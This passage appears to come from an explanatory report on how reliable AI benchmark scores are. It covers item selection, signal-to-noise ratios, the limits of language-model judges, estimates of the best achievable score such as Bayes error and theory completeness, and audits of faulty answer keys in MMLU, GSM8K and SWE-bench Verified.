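An item gives the most information when the model has an even chance of answering it correctly, and the information rises with the square of the item's discrimination, s. At their peaks, an item with s = 2 therefore gives a hundred times as much information as one with s = 0.2. The fitted statistical model allows only positive values of s, so an item on which stronger models do worse can get only a very low s, and the method rarely selects it.

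To check whether their method avoids faulty items, Hofmann and colleagues used an existing set of corrections to MMLU. A random selection of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, while their selection contained 0.01, or about one mislabelled item in every 100 tests. This is strong evidence that the method avoids label errors on MMLU. It doesn't show that most of the avoided items are faulty, because the method also skips sound items that discriminate poorly or are far too easy or hard for the model being tested.

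### Success that rises with scale

Comparing an item with the rest of the benchmark works only if the rest is mostly sound. Evaluators can avoid relying on the other items by checking whether success rises with model size or amount of training, which developers know without any answer key. If larger or longer-trained models do better, the item probably has something to learn, although the models may have learned a leaked answer or a consistent mistake in the key.

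A single item gives too little information for this test when each model answers once, so researchers usually apply it to groups of items. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied 30 benchmarks using 465 models (375 according to their abstract). The models had between 60 million and 32 billion parameters, the numbers whose values are set during training. For a group of models trained with similar computing power, they defined signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. They defined noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over the last few saved versions of its training run, also divided by the average. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the score of a one-billion-parameter model varied within a range of 1.7 percentage points over its last 30 saved versions.

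The main experiment used models trained on 25 collections of text. For every pair of collections, Heineman and colleagues checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model at about a billion parameters. The ratio of signal to noise accounted for about 63 per cent of the variation between benchmarks in how often this happened, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it. In a separate test, they used small models to predict the score of a model with 13 billion parameters. The noise in the large model's score accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in the prediction error.

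The ratio needs a baseline because guessing does not give a ratio of zero. If 25 models all guess independently, the best and worst will differ by about 3.9 standard deviations on average. If each saved version also guesses independently, the expected ratio is about 4. Some widely used benchmarks fell below that for models with a billion parameters. The ratio was 1.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 2.0 on the programming benchmark MBPP. At that size, a lead on either benchmark is very little evidence of which model is better.

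Heineman and colleagues also ranked the 57 subjects in MMLU by this ratio. The top 16 subjects had a higher ratio than the full benchmark, and using only those subjects improved the agreement between small and large models by 2.6 percentage points. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5 per cent of items contain errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. They offer this as evidence that a low ratio may indicate poor quality, but the evidence is weak because chance alone would produce an overlap of about 7 subjects.

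A flat curve is harder to interpret than a rising one. In the table of item types, an item that allows only guessing and a sound but very hard item have the same success rates for every existing system. Heineman and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance on some benchmarks rose above chance only in models trained with large amounts of computing power. *Signal and Noise*, an August 2025 summary from their institute, Ai2, adds that easy science questions separate small models well, while programming and competition mathematics work better for large ones. Fitted statistical models can't tell the two kinds of item apart either. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that items none of their 102 models solved all get effectively the same maximum difficulty, so evaluators must refit the statistical model as better systems appear.

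A finer measure can reveal progress that right-or-wrong grading misses. Heineman and colleagues also measured how much probability a model gave to the text of the correct answer, adjusted for its length. On this measure, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 for GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 for MBPP. Rankings of small models also agreed better with rankings of larger ones on 90 per cent of the benchmarks. The small models were learning something relevant while still failing most of the problems. If an item asked for the next roll of a die, the same measure would improve only until the model gave each face a probability of one in six.

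Easy items can also hide progress at the top of the scale. Hofmann and colleagues tracked a seven-billion-parameter model through the last 30 per cent of its training on HellaSwag, which tests common sense by asking for the most plausible continuation of a text. The model's accuracy on 500 random items wavered around the same level, but its estimated ability, measured on 500 items chosen to match that ability, kept rising until the end.

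### Learning from one random outcome

Training can also fail to improve a model because the feedback is too noisy. Levy tested this with questions whose correct probabilities he knew. He took GSM8K problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage, so a problem with the answer 60 stood for an event with a 60 per cent chance. He then trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, in three ways. For that problem, the first version earned more reward the closer its answer was to 60. The second earned reward for being close to a single random outcome instead, which was 100 with a probability of 60 per cent and 0 otherwise. The third earned reward only for writing its answer in the required format.

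After training, the version rewarded for closeness to the true answer solved about 75 per cent of the problems, and the version rewarded only for format solved about 67.5 per cent. Levy first ran the version with random outcomes twice, generating new random outcomes each time. One run ended close to 75 per cent and the other close to 67.5 per cent. Further runs, measured after 512 examples, averaged about 65 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

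Levy concludes that the random outcomes usually did harm. The evidence for that is weak, since 65 per cent is only one standard deviation below the result for format alone. The difference from training on the true answers is much clearer, at about four standard deviations.

The Brier score shows why learning was so slow. Suppose the true probability is 0.6. Compared with a forecast of 0.5, a forecast of 0.6 has a loss that is 0.09 lower if the event happens and 0.11 higher if it doesn't. Its loss is 0.01 lower on average, but this advantage is only about a tenth of its standard deviation on a single outcome, so roughly 370 independent outcomes are needed before the average advantage reaches 1.96 standard errors. If the model is shown the true probability instead, one example is enough to favor 0.6 over 0.5.

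Levy's training method, GRPO, had the model write 16 or more answers to each question and reinforced those that earned more than the group's average. All the answers to a question were judged against the same random outcome, so writing more of them could not average out the luck in that outcome, just as repeated runs of an evaluation cannot average out the luck in which items were chosen. Only more questions or more outcomes per question could do that. Evaluators of real forecasts also have only one outcome per question, because each event happens only once.

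Standard GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a note dated October 2026, Levy writes that other researchers later found that dropping this step makes a model's probabilities more accurate. He thinks this weakens his results for training on outcomes. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from the method rather than the randomness itself.

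Even so, the experiment clearly shows that a model can fail to learn an answer that is learnable. Each correct probability was the solution to a school arithmetic problem, and the same model could improve on those problems when it was shown the true answers. The learning error could be removed, but 512 random outcomes were too few to do so.

### Why more items cannot correct a single judge

Many benchmarks have no answer key. They ask for an essay, advice or a conversation, and another language model grades the result. The judge adds a source of error that does not shrink as the number of items grows. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, divides the error variance of a system's average score, relative to other systems, into

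σ²_si/n_i + σ²_sj/n_j + σ²_sij/(n_i n_j) + σ²_e/(n_i n_j n_r)

Here n_i is the number of items, n_j the number of judges and n_r the number of times each judge grades the same answer. The first term arises because systems are good at different items. The second, σ²_sj/n_j, arises because judges favour different systems, and it does not contain n_i. If one judge likes long answers more than other judges do, it will overrate a system that writes long answers on every item. Using ten times as many items would only measure that preference more precisely. The last two terms cover a judge's opinions specific to one answer and its inconsistency when it grades the same answer again.

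Anand measures reliability as σ²_s/(σ²_s + error variance), where σ²_s is the variance between systems that remains after averaging over judges and items. With one judge and unlimited items, reliability can rise no higher than

σ²_s/(σ²_s + σ²_sj)

To estimate these quantities, Anand had nine AI judges grade answers from up to 42 systems on three public benchmarks, scoring each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. These included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate, so his main result uses the six current judges. By a common convention, reliability should be at least 0.8.

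| Benchmark | Limit for one judge, from all nine | Limit for one judge, from the current six | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 items, current six |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 1 |

How serious the problem is depends heavily on which judges an evaluator might have used. MT-Bench stays just below the 0.8 threshold even with unlimited items and a current judge, but the other two can pass it. The MT-Bench estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.68 to 0.87.

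The grading instructions matter as much as the number of judges. With MT-Bench's own instructions, a wider scale and reference answers for some questions, the limit rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched material from eight of the nine judges. The number of judges needed with 30 items fell from 18 to 3. The largest improvement came from asking the judge which of two answers is better instead of asking for a grade. In a smaller test of this method, with 11 systems and four judges, the limit for one judge was 0.986. The method introduced a different bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators can balance this by running every comparison in both orders.

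Repeated grading helps only if the judge grades the answer afresh each time. Anand found that 99.8 per cent of his repeated gradings were at first exact copies, because the service he used to reach the judges was returning their stored replies. If he had not noticed, the judges would have appeared almost perfectly consistent.

Adding judges reduces only the errors on which they differ. If every judge scores long answers higher, that shared bias becomes part of σ²_s and raises the measured reliability. Anand's main panel came from only two model families. In a separate test with openly available judges, those from different families disagreed about twice as much as those from the same family, so five judges from one developer may agree closely and still share a mistake.

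## Estimating the best achievable score

To rescale a score correctly, an evaluator needs to know the benchmark's ceiling, but few benchmarks report it. Researchers have estimated ceilings by repeating an event to see how much the result varies, by asking many people to label the same item and counting how often they disagree, and by collecting enough examples of every possible input to work out the best prediction for each.

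### Repeating the event

Repeating an experiment shows how much of a forecaster's error comes from variation in the result itself.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) applied this to machine-learning research in *TasteVal*. In their benchmark, a model or human expert receives a research problem and proposes a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent runs. They took 1,173 experiments with known results from 120 of these series, which covered four problems. They then asked language models to predict each experiment's result from its description and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same series.

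Scores on different problems have different units, so Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the series. An error of 1 means the prediction missed by as much as the score usually changed from one experiment to the next. They capped each error at 2 so that a few wild guesses could not dominate the average.

To estimate the irreducible error, the researchers re-ran 24 of the experiments nine times each with new random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run. From the variance of the repeated scores, they calculated that a forecaster who always predicted an experiment's true mean score would have an expected error of 0.211. If the variation follows a bell curve, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.26, so changing only the seed moved an experiment's score by about a quarter of the usual difference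 between experiments.

Predicting that each score would equal the previous one gave an error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.561. The latest models had covered about half the distance from 0.608 to 0.211, which puts their error at about 0.41. An evaluator who assumed that a perfect forecaster would have no error would conclude that the models had covered only a third of the distance.

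Jaffe and Sherburn describe 0.211 as a lower bound on the irreducible error because the re-runs covered only part of the variation. The coding agent can turn one description into several correct but slightly different programs, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure how much this affects the scores. If the true figure were 0.30, the same models would have covered 64 per cent of the distance instead of half. The projection that models will cover 90 per cent of it by October 2030 also depends on the 0.211 estimate, since the fitted curve levels off there.

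The bound is an estimate from a small sample of experiments. It also assumes the imaginary forecaster predicts the mean, although predicting the median minimizes expected absolute error. If an occasional run fails badly and pulls the mean down, a forecaster who predicted the median could do slightly better than the bound.

Human researchers use repetition for the same purpose. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much identical runs varied, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, a recent model from Anthropic, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

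Repetition works only for events that can happen more than once under the same conditions, which rules out elections and most other world events. The evaluator must also decide which conditions to hold fixed. For example, if the models could read the coding agent's program as well as the description, differences between possible programs would no longer add to the irreducible error.

### Counting how often annotators disagree

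Many benchmarks ask a system to sort items into classes, such as scans with and without signs of disease. The lowest error rate any classifier can reach is the Bayes error. Suppose a share p of the labels for a scan are "disease" and the rest are "no disease". The best a classifier can do is choose the more common label, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), the smaller of the two shares. Averaging this probability over all items gives the Bayes error, and the highest achievable accuracy is one minus the Bayes error.

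*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) turned this formula into an estimation method. The method requires only the shares, not a trained classifier or the items themselves. A hospital could apply it to its doctors' recorded confidence in their diagnoses without storing any patient's scan.

Here is the calculation for five scans.

| Scan | Specialists who see disease | Best answer | Chance that the best answer is wrong |
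|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | Disease | 0% |
| B | 90% | Disease | 10% |
| C | 60% | Disease | 40% |
| D | 50% | Either | 50% |
| E | 20% | No disease | 20% |
| Average | | | 24% |

The estimated Bayes error is 24 per cent, so the ceiling is 76 per cent. These figures apply if the answer key for each scan is one randomly chosen specialist's verdict. If the key lists the majority verdict instead, a solver who can predict the majority gets A, B, C and E right every time, so the ceiling is much higher.

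The table also assumes that the shares are exact, but evaluators have to estimate them from a limited number of annotators. If two specialists examine scan D, they agree half the time, which gives an estimated Bayes error of zero. They disagree the other half of the time, which gives the correct figure of 50 per cent, so the estimate averages 25 per cent. With one specialist per scan, the estimate is always zero because no disagreement can appear.

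Across the five scans, the estimate averages 14.8 per cent with two or three specialists per scan and about 22.8 per cent with fifty, against a true value of 24 per cent. Adding more scans of the same kind would not correct this. The estimate is too low because the formula always takes the smaller share as the error. When the less likely class happens to be in the majority, that is the wrong share, and the scan looks more clear-cut than it is.

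Ishida and colleagues prove that the bias disappears if the evaluator knows which class is truly more likely for each item. The evaluator can then average the share of labels that go against that class, and the errors cancel over many items even with one label each. But evaluators seldom know the more likely class for closely divided items, where this knowledge matters most.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, worked out how large the bias can be. They prove that it can only lower the average estimate, and that with m annotators an item's contribution to it is at most

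p(1 − p) / (|2p − 1| × m)

or √(π/2m), whichever is smaller. For scan B with 50 annotators, the limit is 0.09/(0.8 × 50), or about 0.2 percentage points. For scan D the first expression is infinite and the second gives 18 points, though the actual bias is nearer 6. Most of the bias therefore comes from items on which annotators are almost evenly split, and a benchmark with few such items needs fewer annotators.

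Ushio and colleagues applied their result to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with the ten classes merged into two. For 10,000 images with about 50 labels each, the earlier proof gave an upper limit of 0.557 on the bias, which is uninformative because the Bayes error for two classes cannot exceed 0.5. The new limit is 0.00276, assuming the Bayes error is at most 0.05 per cent, the error rate of a leading classifier on the original labels. The annotators' labels suggest a higher Bayes error, so the limit for those labels should be somewhat looser.

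### Classifiers that seem to beat the limit

Ishida and colleagues compared their estimates of the Bayes error for CIFAR-10 with the error rates of several image classifiers. They merged the ten classes into two in four different ways, and each time the best classifier, a Vision Transformer, had a lower error rate than the estimated Bayes error. By definition, no classifier can have a lower error rate than the true Bayes error except by luck on a limited test set, so either the classifier's score or the estimate was wrong.

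They first suspected that the classifier had overfit the test images, so they tested it on a version of the benchmark without images duplicated from the training set, and on a newly collected set of similar images. Its error rose slightly on the first and considerably on the second, but stayed below the estimated Bayes error both times.

This happened because the two sets of labels came from different procedures. The original CIFAR-10 labels came from searching the internet for words such as "cat", shrinking the images to 32 by 32 pixels, and asking people to remove the mislabelled ones. The annotators whose disagreement Ishida and colleagues measured had seen only the shrunken images and had to choose among ten classes. This was harder, so they disagreed more, and the estimated Bayes error was too high for the original labels.

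Ishida and colleagues then graded the classifier against labels drawn at random from the annotators' answers. Its error now equaled or slightly exceeded the estimated Bayes error. The classifier was therefore close to the best achievable score for the annotators' labels, which is lower than that for the original labels.

They collected new labels for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and made the same comparison. The estimated Bayes error was 3.478 per cent, and a standard classifier, ResNet-18, had an error of 3.852 per cent against labels drawn from the annotators' answers. The true Bayes error probably lies between these two figures, because a limited number of annotators makes the estimate too low on average and no classifier can be expected to beat the Bayes error. A better classifier could remove at most about a tenth of ResNet-18's errors.

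The method gives less clear results for peer review. Ishida and colleagues treated decisions at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, as either acceptance or rejection. They averaged each paper's review scores, weighted by the reviewers' stated confidence, and used the final decisions to convert the averages into probabilities of acceptance. The estimated Bayes error was 6.8 per cent for 2017, 9.6 per cent for 2022 and 8.0 per cent for 2023.

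This kind of figure estimates how often the best guess based on the average score would differ from the conference's decision. Ushio and colleagues interpret it as the chance that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one, but the data do not support that reading because they contain no independent record of which papers were good.

### Correcting shifted labels

Ushio and colleagues propose using isotonic calibration to correct for overconfident or underconfident annotators. The method needs one label per item from the procedure that produced the answer key. The evaluator sorts the items by the annotators' shares, then replaces those shares with probabilities that never decrease along the sorted list and have the smallest possible squared distance from the labels.

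Sorted from lowest share to highest, the five scans are E, D, C, B and A. Suppose that their official labels are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means disease. D has a lower share than C but a higher label, so the method gives both scans the average of their labels, and the new probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The estimated Bayes error falls from 24 to 20 per cent, but with only five scans this result is mostly luck. The guaranteed limit on the estimate's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of items, so halving it can take eight times as many items.

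The correction works if the annotators' shares put the items in the right order, even if the shares are very inaccurate. Making the probabilities match observed frequencies is not enough. Suppose half the scans in a set are obviously healthy and the other half obviously diseased. A method that assigns every scan a 50 per cent probability of disease matches the frequencies perfectly, but it gives an estimated Bayes error of 50 per cent when the true value is zero.

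On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the uncorrected shares gave severe overestimates, and most corrections brought the estimates down to plausible levels. Nobody knows the true Bayes error of either dataset, so Ushio and colleagues also used a test called FeeBee, which adds known amounts of noise to the labels and checks whether the estimate rises as it should. For example, flipping a random tenth of the labels should raise a Bayes error of 3 per cent to 12.4 per cent. Isotonic calibration was among the three best of ten methods on five of six datasets. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the shares, was among the three best on all six, although Ushio and colleagues have no comparable proof that it works.

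### When disagreement is a fair stand-in for chance

Annotators can disagree about a question that has a definite answer. If fifty people who speak no Swahili split evenly over the meaning of *kichwa*, the estimated Bayes error would be close to 50 per cent, but only because the annotators lacked knowledge that a system might have.

Agreement among annotators can instead make the estimated error too low. On a question about a common misconception, nearly everyone may give the same wrong answer. The formula then gives an error close to zero, even though a solver who predicts the annotators' answer will get the question wrong. Isotonic calibration cannot reliably fix this because it preserves the order in which the annotators' shares rank the questions, and that order may be wrong.

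Disagreement among annotators is a reasonable measure of chance when the answer key comes from the same kind of judgement as their labels, based on the same information. This was roughly true when Ishida and colleagues drew the test labels from the annotators' own answers. It would not be true for the five scans if the key came from later biopsies, because a system might detect signs of disease that the specialists had missed, and its accuracy could then exceed 76 per cent. Annotators' careless mistakes also add to disagreement, which then overstates chance unless the answer key contains such mistakes at the same rate.

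### Tabulating every possible input

In the study of school grades by Lundberg and colleagues, hardly any children had identical survey answers, so nobody could estimate the group averages directly. In *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan chose a task with few enough possible inputs to make this possible.

They asked people online to imitate a fair coin by typing sequences of eight heads and tails, with 30 seconds for each sequence. To discourage carelessness, they told participants they would be paid only if a computer could not confidently identify their sequences as human. After removing people who repeated the same sequence too often, they were left with 21,975 sequences from 471 participants.

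When people tried to imitate coin flips, they switched between heads and tails 52.7 per cent of the time instead of 50, and 57 per cent of their sequences began with heads. After tails, heads, tails, they chose heads 60 per cent of the time. Psychologists and economists have long studied such habits, and Kleinberg and colleagues tested two theories of them. In one, people act as if they were drawing heads and tails from an urn without putting them back, so each head makes another head less likely. In the other, every earlier flip makes the opposite result more likely on the next flip, and this effect fades with time.

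One of their tasks was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. There are only 128 possible sequences of seven flips, so the data contained about 170 examples of each on average. Kleinberg and colleagues made a table of how often heads followed each sequence and used these frequencies as predictions. A second task was to tell human sequences from randomly generated ones. In both tasks they scored the predictions by mean squared error on held-out sequences.

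| Method | Error in predicting the eighth flip | Error in spotting human sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Always say 50 per cent | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Urn theory | 0.2494 | 0.2493 |
| Fading-influence theory | 0.2492 | 0.2488 |
| Table | 0.2439 | 0.2422 |

Measured against a perfect error of zero, both theories look almost worthless. But even the table, which uses everything that the earlier flips reveal about the average participant, reduces the error only slightly. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore measure what they call a theory's completeness:

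completeness = (error of guessing − error of the theory) / (error of guessing − lowest achievable error)

Completeness is the rescaled score from earlier, written in terms of errors. For predicting the eighth flip, the better theory has a completeness of 0.0008/0.0061, or 13 per cent. For spotting human sequences, it is 0.0012/0.0078, or 15 per cent. The theories were right that people switch too often, but they missed about 85 per cent of the predictable pattern.

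These percentages are rough. On the eighth flip, the theory's improvement is 0.0008 with a standard error of 0.0007, so the data are compatible with a completeness anywhere from near zero to about twice the reported figure.

Kleinberg and colleagues also looked for the source of the missing accuracy. They trained a decision tree, a simple learning algorithm that repeatedly splits the data into groups, on the features that earlier researchers had considered important, such as the number of heads and the length of runs. The tree achieved 93 per cent of the possible improvement in predicting the eighth flip. Earlier researchers had apparently known which features mattered but combined them poorly.

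A table with 128 entries might also have captured patterns specific to one experiment. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues used the original table to predict sequences from people who had imitated a coin marked "r" and "2", from people who had typed 15 flips at a time, and from students in an older study. The table still predicted better than guessing and both theories, whose completeness never exceeded 20 per cent. When they built new tables for real decisions, the fading-influence theory's completeness was 17 to 21 per cent for baseball umpires' calls and 6 to 11 per cent for online games of rock-paper-scissors.

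### Completeness in other domains

In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues extended the method to choices about money and to games. In the first task, 179 students stated the smallest sure payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. In the second, people chose one of three options in an unfamiliar two-player game. A table can work for these tasks because many people faced the same lotteries and games.

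| Task | Error of the simple baseline | Error of the best theory | Error of the table | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a lottery (squared error) | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Choice in games with no clearly inferior option (share wrong) | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Choice in games where one option stands out (share wrong) | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Eighth imitated coin flip (squared error) | 0.2500 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

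The introduction to the 2019 paper gives 24 per cent for the coin flips, which does not match these errors. For lotteries, the best theory was cumulative prospect theory, which accounts for people misjudging probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. Its error was large, but almost all of it was unavoidable, because the students valued the same lottery differently and no method that makes one prediction per lottery can match them all.

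Completeness depends on the choice of questions as well as on the theory. The same theory of how people play games was 68 per cent complete on one set of games and 97 per cent complete on another. Fudenberg and colleagues warn against concluding that prospect theory is nearly complete in general, because every lottery in their data had only two possible outcomes.

### Why the best result so far is only a lower bound

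The table itself can perform badly when there is too little data. When Fudenberg and colleagues used only a tenth of the coin-flip data, its error was 0.2592, worse than always predicting 50 per cent. Each of the 128 frequencies came from only about 15 sequences, so chance variation in those sequences distorted the predictions.

Even the full table contains some learning error. An average of n flips has an expected squared error of about 0.24/n. With roughly 19,800 training sequences divided among 128 frequencies, this adds about 0.0016 to the table's error. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate this sampling error at below 0.0001, but their results for smaller samples support the larger figure. Applying the same correction to every sample containing at least 20 per cent of the data gives an irreducible error between 0.2425 and 0.2427. On that estimate, the best theory's completeness for the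 eighth flip is about 11 per cent instead of 14.

A record benchmark score likewise gives only a minimum for the ceiling. If a system legitimately reaches an expected accuracy of 80 per cent, a better one might reach 90. Researchers who lack enough data for a table often use their best learning algorithm instead, which can make them overestimate completeness. On the games with no clearly inferior option, a standard algorithm based on many decision trees was wrong 45 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for the table. Measured against the algorithm, the theory would appear to have captured 81 per cent of the achievable improvement, rather than the 68 per cent measured against the table.

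A single measured score is weaker evidence than a system's expected score. If ten equally capable systems take the same test, the highest score can exceed the winner's true ability by luck. A system that has seen the answers can also exceed the ceiling for systems that haven't. Errors in the answer key also affect what a high score means, though evaluators can sometimes remove them by hand.

### A ceiling for a fixed set of inputs

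All three methods estimate the best score for a solver with particular information. Fudenberg and colleagues demonstrated this by giving the table less information. When they grouped the coin-flip sequences only by flips four to seven, the table achieved 36 per cent of the improvement possible with all seven flips, and when they grouped them only by the number of heads, it achieved 59 per cent. A researcher who had recorded only the number of heads would have found a higher irreducible error and judged the same theories to be more complete.

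More information can lower the error further. The first seven flips may not contain everything useful for predicting the eighth, and Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that a participant's typing speed might help. In the lottery study, they sorted people into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries and made separate predictions for each group. The table's error fell from 65.58 to 55.45, although the two figures come from different sets of test answers. Prospect theory was still 96 per cent complete when fitted to each group separately, but its error of 57.14 was below 65.58, the estimated minimum for predictions that ignore who is answering.

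## Wrong answer keys, faulty tests and scores that are too high

Evaluators can correct a wrong answer key once they find it, but they cannot tell from a score which points were lost because of it. To find out, someone has to work out the answers again.

### How errors enter an answer key

Many label errors are copying errors. Students collected the questions in MMLU, a knowledge test in 57 subjects, from free sources online. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, drew 100 questions at random from each subject and had 14 experts check all 5,700, where possible against the original source. Some chemistry questions had run over several lines in the source, so part of the question appeared as option A and the real option D was missing. An econometrics question refers to "equation 16", which the solver can't see. Questions on professional law don't specify that American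 law applies. The answer key for one logic question marks one formula correct and another wrong, though they differ only in a redundant pair of brackets.

More than 9 per cent of the sampled questions had a fault. After adjusting for the sample's equal weighting of subjects, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49 per cent of the whole test is faulty. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of its 100 sampled questions, including 33 with a wrong key. When they counted only the virology questions without faults, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 60 to 91 per cent, and Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to joint first.

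The rise in the scores is much better evidence than the change in the ranking. Only 43 of the sampled virology questions were sound, so the joint leaders' 93 per cent and the next group's 91 per cent differ by one question.

The models in this audit are long out of date, but random sampling is still the fairest way to estimate an error rate because it does not depend on which items the models fail. But it is a slow way to clean a benchmark, since most of the checked items are sound.

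### Re-labelling fifteen benchmarks

It takes less work to check only the questions that models get wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave several leading language models questions from fifteen older benchmarks, ranging from one-step arithmetic to reading comprehension and questions about photographs. They then inspected by hand each question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the key if it was wrong and the question was sound, and they removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete, such as a GSM8K problem in which a farm has ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty by the end.

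They call the results platinum benchmarks, meaning benchmarks on which a perfect score should be possible. 3,000 of the 3,662 questions remained. More than half of the removed questions came from the photograph benchmark. The table gives the counts for six of the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Keys corrected | Share of models' errors caused by the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
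| SingleEq (simple arithmetic) | 109 | 9 | 0 | 93% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| TabFact (reading tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 75% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |

To get the last column, Vendrow and colleagues compared the average number of errors per model before and after the revision. On SVAMP, the average fell from 18.8 to 4.3. They could make this comparison for fourteen benchmarks, eight of which had caused more than half of the apparent errors.

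The remaining errors were real, and some were on very easy questions. All 24 models, which were current in January 2025, got at least one of the 274 remaining GSM8K questions wrong. Most of them also failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out badly because "it got full of ink". The models had to say whether "it" was the pen or the coffee. When asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first one more than 85 per cent of the time. Developers had stopped using many of these benchmarks because they blamed the last few per cent of errors on bad labels, but on GSM8K bad labels accounted for only about half of those errors.

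The GSM8K figures also show that models can match the official answer to a faulty question. The 300 original questions included 26 that Vendrow and colleagues later removed (about 9 per cent, although their introduction gives a rate of 5 per cent). The average model made 10.1 errors on the original set and 5.2 on the revised one, so it must have matched the official answer on about 21 of the 26. A solver who notices that a question changes from ten stalls to twenty can often guess which number the writer used. The share of faulty questions therefore limits how far the highest achievable score can fall, but the actual fall can be much smaller.

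The number of faults this method finds is a minimum. If every model reads an ambiguous question as its writer did, or makes the same mistake as the answer key, nobody inspects the question.

### SWE-bench Verified

Software benchmarks use automatic tests instead of an answer key. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from a problem report for one of twelve open-source Python projects. A system receives the report and the project's code as it was before the repair, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code) without seeing the tests. The patch must pass the new tests that came with the original programmer's repair, as well as older tests of features that should still work. Because programmers write the new tests to check their own repair, a different repair can be correct and still fail them.

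OpenAI tried to exclude such cases when it created the benchmark in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which began after the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models' limitations. It chose 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

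OpenAI judged at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent) to be seriously flawed, which is 16 per cent of the benchmark. In 49 of them, the tests were too strict. For example, one task's tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentions, so a correct patch fails unless it uses that name. In another 26, the tests check for something the report did not ask for. In one of these, the original programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, and the tests cover all three even though the task describes only one. The other seven tasks had various problems.

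If nobody could pass the 82 flawed tasks and every other task were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent, and a score of 80.9 would be almost perfect. Neither assumption is reliable, because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the tasks, and its GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible.

An earlier estimate of the error rate was much lower, at 5 to 10 per cent. It comes from *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Brand and Denain started from the 85 tasks that none of the five best entries had solved, examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6 per cent of the benchmark. Also applying the rate to tasks that only one or two of the five entries had solved raised the estimate to 10 per cent.

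OpenAI's figure is almost three times the 6 per cent, for two reasons that matter about equally. OpenAI started with 1.6 times as many difficult tasks, and it found faults in a share of them that was 1.7 times as large. The second difference is surprising, because Brand and Denain say they judged strictly to get an upper bound. They checked only 40 tasks, so luck may explain part of the difference. OpenAI also had at least six people looking for faults in each task. Epoch AI's current page, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives Epoch AI's old estimate of 5 to 10 per cent.

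Both audits covered only tasks that systems tend to fail. This is an efficient way to find tests that reject good patches, but it can't find tests that accept bad ones. Correcting only the faults found this way can raise scores but rarely lowers them.

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked software maintainers whether they would accept AI-written patches and the original human patches into their projects. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, so METR divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by 0.68 to make the comparison fair. The adjusted rates were still on average about 24 percentage points lower than the scores from the automatic tests.

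Lenient tests account for only part of this gap, since a maintainer can reject a working patch because it is badly written. But the same benchmark can make systems look worse than they are on some tasks and better than they are on others.

### SWE-bench Pro and the broken tasks that systems passed

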